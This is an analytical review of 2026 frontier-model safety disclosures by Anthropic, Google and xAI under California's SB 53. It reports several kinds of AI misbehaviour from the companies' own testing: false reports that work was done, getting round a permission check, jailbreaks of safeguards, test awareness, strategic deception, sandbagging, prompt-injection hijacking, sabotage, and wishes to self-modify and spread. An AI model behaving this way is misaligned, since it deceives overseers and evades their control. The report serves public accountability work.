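The decision on CB-2 was much closer. The strongest evidence that the model had reached it came from a 16-hour exercise on a defensive problem, protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But there were only six teams and one problem, and every team had the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, not a measurement.

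Mythos 5 also did well on unpublished tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. It scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled human participants at predicting how RNA sequences would perform.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, mainly because it rarely produced ideas that the testers considered new and its strategic judgement was poor. It carried out plans despite noticing flaws in them, and reviewers repeatedly made it revise optimistic designs. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test any of the designs in a laboratory, so it does not know whether they would have worked.

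Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but that without safeguards it was close to the threshold and "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." Both can be true because CB-2 requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist throughout a weapons project, and speeding up a team that already has experts falls short of that. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to expert-level help, which is a lower bar, so a model that has not crossed CB-2 could still pose a catastrophic risk under the Act.

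Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones as low but higher than for any previous model, "with significant uncertainty". It also wrote that a determined, sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of getting the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing its weights. Fable 5's classifiers do not protect against theft. Anthropic left a fuller account of the remaining risk to a later Risk Report.

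### Cyberattack

The FCF has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful help with known methods of attack but depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can run operations by itself, develop new methods of attack and adapt to stay inside a network. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, although it was the strongest model the company had tested on cyber tasks. It built a working exploit in 88.4 per cent of 250 attempts when given crashes already found in the Firefox browser. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, did so in 70.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8, the public model released in May, in 8.8 per cent.

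The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated networks. The model completed an attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 21 of 23 but did not finish, and it failed on an industrial control system. The institute judged that the model could attack small, weakly protected networks once it had a way in.

Anthropic gives no argument for the Tier 1 rating comparable to its long discussion of CB-2. The likely argument comes from the institute's caveats that the networks were small and undefended and that the model was given a starting point and a goal. In February, OpenAI had applied its High cyber rating to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule that level out. Anthropic kept the lower rating but added safeguards to Fable 5. These may protect users of the public model as well as a higher rating would,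 but Anthropic presents them as its own choice, so the FCF would probably not stop it from relaxing them.

Much of the cyber chapter concerns attempts to break those safeguards:

- Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5 per cent of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, against 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.
- A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and two succeeded on single tasks.
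- The UK institute found a way to get answers to individual harmful requests within a few hours. In about two more days it extended the method to some steps of longer attacks, though not reliably to whole ones. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic acknowledged that contestants could not automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked, as real attackers might. The public contestants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5. The institute attacked Fable 5's final safeguards and partly succeeded within days, which casts some doubt on Anthropic's description of them as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. But the institute cautioned that the time and effort it spent do not measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others.

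### Automated research and misalignment

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic judged that neither had happened, mainly because its staff had used Mythos 5 extensively and did not find it close to replacing them.

Anthropic supported this claim with a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them the model presented an unchecked guess as fact, in 16 it wrongly reported that work was finished or verified, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case it tried to record a colleague as the author of its code, which would have removed the need for a second approval, but a permission check stopped it.

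The evidence on speed is harder for outsiders to assess, partly because Anthropic withholds some internal measures for competitive reasons. Mythos 5 exceeds the top human thresholds on all but one of the company's automated research tests, so those tests can no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview are both above the earlier trend by a similar amount. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump rather than the start of an acceleration, which is plausible but rests on only two models.

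METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

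Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". It found no sign of hidden long-term goals, though the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Two findings weaken the case for this rating. Mythos 5 showed more signs than earlier models of knowing it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may be a worse guide to its behaviour elsewhere. When the UK institute started the model partway through an attempt to compromise research, it continued the attempt more often than its predecessors did. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous, because the testers had written the opening steps for it.

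On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the misalignment risk rating in the card's executive summary from "low" to "very low", matching the detailed section. For the two weeks before that, anyone who read only the executive summary, the part of the card most like a statutory summary, saw a rating that overstated the risk.

### Which results belong to which model

Anthropic wrote that it tested whichever form suited the question and would identify that form clearly, which it mostly did. The chapters on dangerous abilities cover Mythos 5, because removing the safeguards shows what the underlying model can do. The tests of refusals give separate figures for each form. The outside evaluators' work is more mixed.

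| Outside body | What it did | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Software and research tasks | A pre-release version of Mythos 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Simulated network attacks | Early versions of Mythos 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Attacks on cyber safeguards | The launch version of Fable 5's safeguards |
| Deloitte | Expert testing on biological weapons | An earlier version trained without refusals |
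| Dyno Therapeutics | Tests of biological sequence design | The final Mythos 5 |
| Gray Swan | Two jailbreak contests | Fable 5 in the private one, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards in the public one |
| Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, ALICE | Attacks on cyber safeguards | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |

Readers who follow the notes can usually work out which version produced a result, but they have to accept Anthropic's judgement that the substitutes were close enough. Anthropic did not directly compare the final Mythos 5 with the earlier version used for much of the biological testing. The amount of detail about each evaluator's involvement also varies. The card lists about 20 hours for 10a Labs but gives no figure for METR.

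The largest gap in the system card is Fable 5's cyber ability. Anthropic published no cyber capability results for Fable 5, reasoning that it performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 because the classifiers pass cyber requests to that model. The actual scores are in the Opus 4.8 card. On one test of building browser exploits, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic does not report how far Fable 5, the stronger model, had got by then.

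Fable 5 generally matches Mythos 5 on ordinary benchmarks unless a classifier blocks a request. R&D World (2026) compiled scores of 85.0 for both models on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, but 84.3 for Fable 5 and 88.0 for Mythos 5 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice, whereas through the API the request fails unless the developer has arranged otherwise.

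Several outside organisations also could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8, and even professionals could not readily tell which model they were using (*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI). Anthropic had warned at launch that its approach was "deliberately more conservative" and said it expected fewer harmless requests to be diverted over time (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). It explained in the card that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner.

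Fable 5 at first had a hidden safeguard that limited its usefulness for building frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that users would not see this happening, in a passage that a reader quoted in the Hacker News discussion *System Card*. A researcher would have had no way to tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best answer. Critics could object to the hidden limit only because Anthropic had disclosed it. By 11 June Anthropic had replaced it with a visible switch to an Opus model, and it rewrote the card and listed the changes at the front.

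On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to both models after a US government export-control directive, but the card stayed online, according to software vendor Bike4Mind's archive page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. Anthropic later announced that it was redeploying Fable 5. SB 53 would not require a new report for redeploying an unchanged model.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an early card under the Act, was public by 6 February. It included a long assessment of the model's alignment, but Anthropic published its full argument about sabotage in a separate report on 10 February. There it argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". The report did not cover harms that people intend.

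The gap of at least four days matters if Anthropic made the sabotage assessment under the FCF, which covers that risk, because a summary would then have been due by the release date, though the full report could follow. On the same day, Anthropic also corrected the card's account of an earlier commitment, so that it applied to future "frontier models" more capable than Opus 4.5 rather than future "models". Anthropic said this matched the original wording, but the corrected commitment was narrower than what readers of the February card had been told.

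Later that month, version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP introduced recurring Risk Reports and review by outside experts, as *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports* described. A Risk Report covers all the company's models and safeguards together, and a system card explains how one new model changes that assessment. In June Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers publish both, along with a safety framework, and issue a risk report at least every six months. SB 53 does not require a periodic public report, so outsiders depend on Anthropic's voluntary policy for the fullest account of its risks.

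This division changed the contents of the June card. Anthropic included its update on misalignment and explained the CB-2 decision at length, because the model was the most capable it had trained. It shortened other material, printing results for only five of its automated research tasks and referring readers to the Opus 4.6 card for descriptions of them. It also dropped Cybench, a set of hacking tests that no longer distinguishes between strong models. Thresholds changed too, since a revised risk category had replaced AI R&D-4 from an older version of the RSP, which makes verdicts from different cards harder to compare.

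When a model is not its most capable, Anthropic relies on its earlier findings. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assessed that model partly by comparison with Fable 5. This avoids repetition, and it is reasonable to expect a weaker model to pose less risk. But an error in assessing the stronger model would carry over to the others, and a reader of a single card sees only part of the evidence.

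Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, has raised a related objection. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with the decision to release that model but thought Anthropic's evaluation process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he argued that the risk of misalignment was rising with each model while the rating stayed at "very low". Anthropic partly conceded this by adding that the risk was higher than before Mythos Preview, but the rating has no number attached, so it cannot show how much higher.

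In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz questioned Anthropic's use of a model's failures as reassurance. In one expensive 24-hour study, the model had sat idle for eight hours. He wrote that a smart user would have noticed and fixed the problem, so the failure was poor evidence of what the model could do. Anthropic had argued the opposite in June, saying that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes considerable expertise and that results fall off quickly without it. That is a good reason to expect less from an ordinary user, but a weaker one for the well-resourced teams that CB-2 is about, which could afford the expertise.

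Anthropic again covered two models in one card on 1 September, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz put its length at more than 200 pages and recommended reading it alongside a Risk Report from August. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, Anthropic again treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. It rated the risk from misalignment "low", the word it had removed from the Fable 5 summary in June as a mistake.

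## Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro: a short model card that relies on other documents

In February 2026 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, an upgrade of November 2025's Gemini 3 Pro, which Google called its most advanced model for complex tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has nine pages, three of them on severe risks. Ten of its sections contain little more than a link to the Gemini 3 Pro model card.

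The card does not mention SB 53 or the model's training compute, so outsiders cannot confirm that the Act covers the model. Google is not known to have published any other report for this release. On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind promises "full results" in separate safety reports, but at the end of July 2026 the page listed only a report for Gemini 3 Pro.

### The eleven items in the card

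| No. | Item | Where it is | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Website | In the card | A link to the Google DeepMind site |
| 2 | Means of contact | Not found | Nothing in this card or the Gemini 3 Pro card |
| 3 | Release date | Partly in the card | "Published: February 2026", with no day and no separate release date |
| 4 | Supported languages | Not found | Mentions of multilingual tests, but no list in either card |
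| 5 | Kinds of output | In the card | Text only |
| 6 | Intended uses | In the card | Coding, multi-step tasks, long or mixed-media inputs, and algorithm design |
| 7 | General restrictions | By link | One sentence pointing to the Gemini 3 Pro card, and links to terms of service |
| 8 | Summary of risk assessments | In the card | Five areas of risk; most of the methods are in a report on Gemini 3 Pro |
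| 9 | Results | In the card | A verdict in each area, with a few scores |
| 10 | Third-party evaluators | Not found | Nothing about outside testing of this model |
| 11 | Other steps under the framework | Partly in the card | A statement that Google continues to "deploy mitigations" in two areas; details by link |

In the card's only reference to testers, Google writes that specialists "who sit outside of the model development team" attacked the model, but does not say that they came from outside Google.

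The acceptable usage entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on page 5 of its model card, is a single sentence with a link to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). The link opens that document at the beginning, and the matching entry is on page 5. There Google lists four kinds of system that people should not build the model into, such as systems that break the law or spread misinformation. It also says that its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy applies, so the reader has to open a third document for the full rules. The terms of service are also separate, and they differ between the Gemini API and Google Cloud.

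Finding Google's safety policies takes one step fewer, because the older card lists six kinds of content that Google tries to stop its models from producing, including hate speech, material that sexually exploits children, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus.

These links are a minor inconvenience when the same rules apply to both models, but they work less well for facts about a particular model. A reader who follows the link for Gemini 3.1 Pro's known limitations finds a statement that Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ends in January 2025, and has to guess whether that is also true of the upgrade. Google also says it may update its model cards, so a change to the older card could alter what Google tells users about the newer model without any change to the newer card.

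### What Google reported about catastrophic risk

Google assesses severe risks under its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), first published in May 2024. The framework is built on critical capability levels (CCLs), the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold below each CCL. If a model stays under that threshold, no model developed before the next round of tests should reach the CCL.

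Google wrote that it had carried out a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in Deep Think mode, a setting for harder problems. It reached these verdicts:

| Area | What Google reported | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Highly accurate and actionable information, but not new or complete enough at critical stages to help attackers with low to medium resources significantly | Not reached | Not reached |
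| Cyberattack | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro; Deep Think did not add to its ability | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | At most 3.6 times the odds of changing beliefs, compared with material not produced by AI; the same as Gemini 3 Pro | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI research | An average of 1.27 on a set of research tasks where a human-written solution scores 1; Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.04 | Not reached | Not reached |
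| Misalignment (exploratory) | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro at acting unnoticed; better at understanding its own situation | Not reached | Not reached |

Detail matters most for cyberattack, the only area in which the model had crossed the alert threshold, but the cyber entry gives no scores. Google had reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer, more realistic one. For 3.1 Pro it reported only an increase, so readers can't tell whether the new model solved, for example, one of the 13 or six.

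Google gives the model's research score but not the alert threshold to compare it with. The model did better on average than the human-written solutions. In one task it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google says the average is still below the alert threshold, but readers cannot tell by how much.

Small changes in wording suggest that the margins have shrunk. In November Google described Gemini 3 Pro's research score as "substantially below" the alert threshold, and in February it described the new model's score as below it. Gemini 3 Pro's information about weapons was "occasionally actionable", whereas 3.1 Pro's could be "highly accurate and actionable". Google may not have intended the comparison, but without scores readers have little else to judge by.

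The CCLs also don't match the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Google ties them to "severe" harm, which the 17 April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not quantify in deaths or dollars. That version added lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but might still fall into Google's lower category. Google had no such category for weapons in February, so its finding that the model was below the CCL does not settle whether the model posed a catastrophic risk under the Act.

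### What the November 2025 report contained

Before the Act applied, Google had published much more about Gemini 3 Pro. It released an eight-page card and the 25-page *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025). Both contain the same results table, but the rest of the report explains how Google got the results and how far to trust them.

In the cyber section, Google says it worked out the cost of each step in more than ten major attacks from the previous 15 years and estimated how much AI could reduce those costs. It gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 11 challenges, two of them through shortcuts the testers did not intend. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both without the shortcuts, and kept them in the count.

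Readers need the November report to understand the manipulation figure in the February card. Google had recruited 610 people through an online platform. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and the others read flashcards with common arguments. Google then compared how much each group's opinions changed and whether its members would donate money or sign a petition. The 3.1 Pro card gives the resulting ratio for the new model, but not how many people took part or what they did.

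Outside evaluators also feature throughout the November report. Google did not name them, give their hours or say what access they had, so this was a weak account by the standard of the July 2025 draft of SB 53. It did report what they found:

- **Chemical and biological weapons:** the model could save time for people with technical training, but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to those with less.
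- **Cyberattack:** it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones.
- **Sabotage of AI research:** it was better at this than earlier Gemini models, but did not consistently manage complex sabotage in several steps.
- **Deception:** it showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

Google's experts accepted the finding on deception but thought it very unlikely to lead to severe harm, because Gemini 3 Pro was not good enough at acting unnoticed (it passed 1 of 4 tests) or at understanding its own situation (3 of 11).

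That reassurance is weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new model succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model could solve consistently. One of them requires a model to notice and change a setting that limits the length of its answers. Google judged the results on the other tests too inconsistent to reach the alert threshold, and the model's ability to act unnoticed had barely changed, so the November conclusion may still hold. But the card reports no test of whether 3.1 Pro tends to deceive, and the argument it links to relies on the older model's limitations.

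Google also reported in November that it had checked Gemini 3 Pro for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. It found none, though the model often recognised that it was in an artificial environment. Google published examples of the model's reasoning, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading". The February card does not show whether Google repeated these checks. It also has nothing comparable to the November report's account of filters, jailbreak testing and protection of the model's weights, or to its short statement that the launch had gone through internal review.

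The Act did not necessarily cause this reduction. Google DeepMind had said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, and a spokesperson told Fortune the same about safety reports that year. Gemini 3.1 Pro belongs to the Gemini 3 family, so a short card was consistent with the company's existing practice. Fortune also quoted an expert who warned that a fine-tuned model can behave very differently from the original.

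### Can a link satisfy the Act?

SB 53 has no rule on linking to other documents. Whether a developer can rely on an older model's documents depends on how a court would read the merger clause and the requirement for four risk summaries.

Google's best argument is that the Act requires only summaries and the card contains them. The card gives a verdict for the new model in every area, and Google says it based those verdicts on a full evaluation of that model. The links mostly lead to background that had not changed, such as the rules on use and the design of the tests. Copying 25 pages of methods into each new card would make the new findings harder to spot. The legislature also scaled back the fuller July draft, which suggests that it did not expect a full scientific account at each release.

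The argument against Google is that the merger clause refers to a single larger document, while the Gemini 3 Pro card is a separate document about a different model. The four summaries also concern the model the developer is releasing, so a report on Gemini 3 Pro cannot show who tested 3.1 Pro or what safeguards Google applied to it. If a link were enough, a company could publish one thorough report and link to it for years while its models changed.

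Neither argument settles the matter for the whole card, because the items differ. Google probably meets items 8 and 9, since the summaries are in the card itself, even if they are thin. Item 7 is less certain. The rules apply to the new model and a reader can find them in two steps, but a strict court could hold that they are not in the report. The card covers item 11 in a few words and relies on the old report for the rest.

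Item 10 is the clearest failure, and the linked documents do not satisfy it either. The outside testers in the November report examined an early version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google does not say whether they or anyone else tested 3.1 Pro. If nobody did, one sentence saying so would have met the requirement. Items 2 and 4 are also missing from both cards, although the information may be elsewhere on Google's website.

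### Criticism and Google's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who also reviewed Anthropic's cards, was glad that Google had run its tests and published at least a brief summary. But he considered summaries alone unacceptable for a model that might be at the frontier, and thought they set a very poor precedent. Google is not known to have responded to his comments on the card.

Google did reply to a related complaint. Shortly before the card appeared, it had given some paying subscribers an upgraded Deep Think mode without publishing any safety results. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, asked whether he had missed the system card. He argued that companies that publish nothing should not escape the scrutiny faced by those that disclose risks. Google corrected its first response, then said that its framework did not require a new assessment for the upgrade, but that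 it had done extra safety testing and would share the results soon.

The 3.1 Pro card contains results for Deep Think. Mowshowitz concluded that the upgraded mode had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. If he is right, customers were using the new model before its card existed, and the report the Act required at deployment was late.

### From Flash-Lite to Argon

Google relied on links even more in its next card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026), dated 3 March, covers a cheaper and faster model in six pages. Google did not report any frontier-safety tests of Flash-Lite itself, reasoning that the model was unlikely to reach any CCL because it was less capable than 3.1 Pro, which had not reached one. To find the evidence, a reader has to go from the Flash-Lite card to the 3.1 Pro card and then to the report on Gemini 3 Pro.

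The inference about dangerous abilities is sound if Google measured the gap between the models correctly. It is less useful for assessing safeguards, since a weaker model could be easier to jailbreak. It is unclear whether the Act required a report for Flash-Lite.

The April framework gave Google more room to avoid new assessments. In November, Google said it would reassess a later version of a model if that version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Now it will do so only if it also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google uses the same two conditions to decide whether a model is substantially modified, so its confidence in an old assessment helps determine whether it must publish a new report. The framework contains no promise to publish a report for each model, and it mentions SB 53 only in the URL of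 a footnote link to Anthropic's compliance plan.

Google kept to short, linked cards through the summer. Google DeepMind's August card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable usage. Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*, puts the Gemini 3.8 Flash card at 2 September. Google is not known to have issued a separate safety report for that model.

Google resumed publishing a separate report in October, with Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on outside testing for each kind of misuse, on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, and on loss of control. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, wrote that the report was 217 pages long and the accompanying model card 14. He quoted Google as saying it had expanded its reporting because models were advancing quickly and managing their risks required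 "greater transparency and accountability to the public".

Google also had more to report, because it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the CCLs for cyberattack and biological weapons, or the tracked level for evading human oversight. Mowshowitz approved of the longer report but found many of its scores impossible to interpret. He also accused Google of switching between 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro as the comparison for Argon so that Argon always came out ahead.

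Argon was the first model of a new generation, so Google's old rule of one full report per family would also explain why it published a full report again. An upgrade to Argon will be a better test of whether Google has changed its practice.

The timing of the Argon report is a separate issue under the Act. Google gave the model to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme from 30 September, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. It opened access to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, according to its launch post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The company's list gives the same date for the model card, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to safety that day.

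The date on the list may be the date of an update, so Google could have published an earlier version of the card in September. If it did not, the defenders had the model for 13 days before the card appeared. Google could argue that the programme was mainly evaluation because it was still collecting feedback from early testers and adjusting the safeguards. But it had also announced prices and described the programme as the start of a rollout, and defenders who use a model to find flaws in their own software are using it for its intended purpose.

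## xAI's Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5: model cards dated after launch

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, was releasing models before their safety documents when no law forbade it. In July 2025 it launched Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, and published one later. In 2026, with SB 53 in force, the cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 also came after the models.

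xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, after Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year, which puts its AI business well inside the Act's upper tier. SpaceXAI does not publish training compute for its models, but it has accepted that the Act applies to it, and its framework contains a statement of compliance.

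### What xAI promised in its framework

xAI last updated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the Act's main duties took effect. xAI (2025) wrote there that the framework complies with SB 53, quoted the Act's definition of catastrophic risk and divided the dangers into malicious use and loss of control. It set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

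- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- The model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone presses it to lie.

Neither condition limits what a model may be able to do. The first measures how well the safeguards work, and the second allows a model to lie in almost half of the test's cases. xAI also named tests of dangerous capabilities, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory problems, and the Cybench hacking tests. It did not say what score on either would lead it to add safeguards or withhold a model, but it said it planned to add more thresholds.

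xAI promised little about publication. It said that it "may" share benchmark results with relevant audiences when it made a major release, and it kept open the possibility of releasing a model whose expected benefits outweighed the risks a benchmark had identified. The deadline for a release report therefore comes from the Act alone.

A second framework with the same title took effect on 30 June 2026, eight days before the launch of Grok 4.5. xAI (2026) based this version on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and did not mention SB 53. The framework named four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. xAI dropped both numerical conditions, but the new text was firmer in one respect, because it made risk evaluations a precondition for public release.

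It is unclear whether the June version replaced the December one for California's purposes, and xAI's model cards do not make this clear. If it did, dropping the only two numerical thresholds looks like a material change, which the Act requires a developer to justify publicly within 30 days. The June framework contains no such justification, although xAI could have published one separately. If the December version still applies, xAI has two frameworks with the same name and different contents.

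### When the models and their cards appeared

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2025 | xAI updates its framework for SB 53 |
| By 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 is available to the public on xAI's web and mobile apps |
| 7 April | Date on the Grok 4.20 card |
| 30 June | The second framework takes effect |
| 8 July | SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 |
| 14 July | Date on the Grok 4.5 card |
| 17 July | Grok 4.5 becomes available to API users in the European Union |
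| 20 July | SpaceXAI revises the Grok 4.5 card |
| 12 August | SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.6, and its card bears the same date |
| 17 August | SpaceXAI revises the Grok 4.6 card |

xAI first offered Grok 4.20 as a public beta. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company wrote that the model was already publicly available on its consumer apps. It did not give a release date, so a reader cannot tell from the card how many days or weeks had passed.

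The delay for Grok 4.5 is easier to measure. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) announced on 8 July that developers could use the model that day through the company's API, its Grok Build coding tool and the code editor Cursor. The announcement gave prices and benchmark scores but did not mention a model card. SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* confirm the API date, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered the launch the same day. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026), published on the trade site Forkast, reported that the model had come with no safety documentation.

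If the printed date is right, the card appeared six days after American customers, including Californians, got the model and three days before European API users did. SpaceXAI had said at launch that Europe would have to wait until mid-July, and it may have had several reasons for the delay.

The evidence conflicts on whether Grok 4.6 had a model card at launch. The card carries the launch date, but a day later Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported that the model had shipped without one, for the second release in a row. Forkast may have missed the card, or SpaceXAI may have published it after the date on its cover. Compliance with the Act depends on when the card was published, which the printed date does not prove.

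### The eleven items in the two cards

| No. | Item | Grok 4.20 card | Grok 4.5 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Website | Link to x.ai | Links to pages on x.ai |
| 2 | Means of contact | An e-mail address, for press and all other inquiries | Nothing |
| 3 | Release date | Only the date of the card | Only the date of the card, six days after launch |
| 4 | Supported languages | Five named, with "several dozen others" | Nothing; six languages appear in a description of a safety test |
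| 5 | Kinds of output | Text, and images through a separate tool | "Primarily" text; only the inputs are listed |
| 6 | Intended uses | A general assistant for everyday and professional tasks | Coding, engineering, design and office work |
| 7 | General restrictions | Link to the usage policy; no high-risk decisions without human oversight | The same |
| 8 | Summary of risk assessments | Tests grouped by the framework's risk areas | Tests of biology, chemistry and cyberattack, with no reference to the framework |
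| 9 | Results | Scores, with a short verdict in most areas | Scores; one verdict, on biology and chemistry |
| 10 | Third-party evaluators | Unnamed evaluators tested an early version | Nothing on catastrophic risk |
| 11 | Other steps under the framework | Refusal training and input filters | Refusal training, instructions and filters |

The earlier card is shorter than the first version of the later one, at eight pages to 22, but it is the better report under SB 53. Its introduction has headings for supported languages, output types and intended uses, in the same order as the Act's list, which suggests that xAI wrote it with the statute in mind. It also cites the framework as the basis for its tests of dangerous capabilities.

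SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 has a different purpose. The company wrote that the card was mainly meant "to detail the capabilities" of the model, so that readers would know where it is most useful. Sections on coding, office work, AI research and search come before any on safety. The card does not mention SB 53 or either framework, and it omits the languages and contact address that xAI had listed three months earlier.

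### What xAI reported about Grok 4.20

xAI divided the Grok 4.20 card into malicious use, loss of control and dangerous abilities, so a reader can set most of it beside the December framework. On MASK the model was dishonest 27 per cent of the time, down from 43 per cent for Grok 4 and inside the 50 per cent limit. The other numerical condition is harder to check. xAI wrote that its input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge, but did not give the rate, so the card leaves open whether the model met the limit of 1 in 20.

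Some of the other results are unflattering, which is to xAI's credit:

- The model complied with 30 per cent of the requests in AgentHarm, a test in which it must carry out plainly malicious tasks such as fraud or cybercrime. The testers used no jailbreak.
- Instructions hidden in the material it was working on hijacked it in 33 per cent of attempts.
- In an automated audit, it cooperated with misuse in 32 per cent of agentic cases when its operator's instructions encouraged it, against 16 per cent for Grok 4. xAI attributed the rise to better obedience to instructions.

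In the audit's sabotage tests, Grok 4.20 acted against xAI's interests in 4 per cent of cases, down from 12 per cent for Grok 4. This happened when the testers gave it wide powers and showed it evidence of extreme harm, such as a plan to flood a village. When asked what it would do without duties or constraints, it expressed wishes to modify itself, increase its own intelligence and spread. Such answers are weak evidence about behaviour, but they are relevant to the Act's third kind of incident, a model evading control, and xAI chose to publish them.

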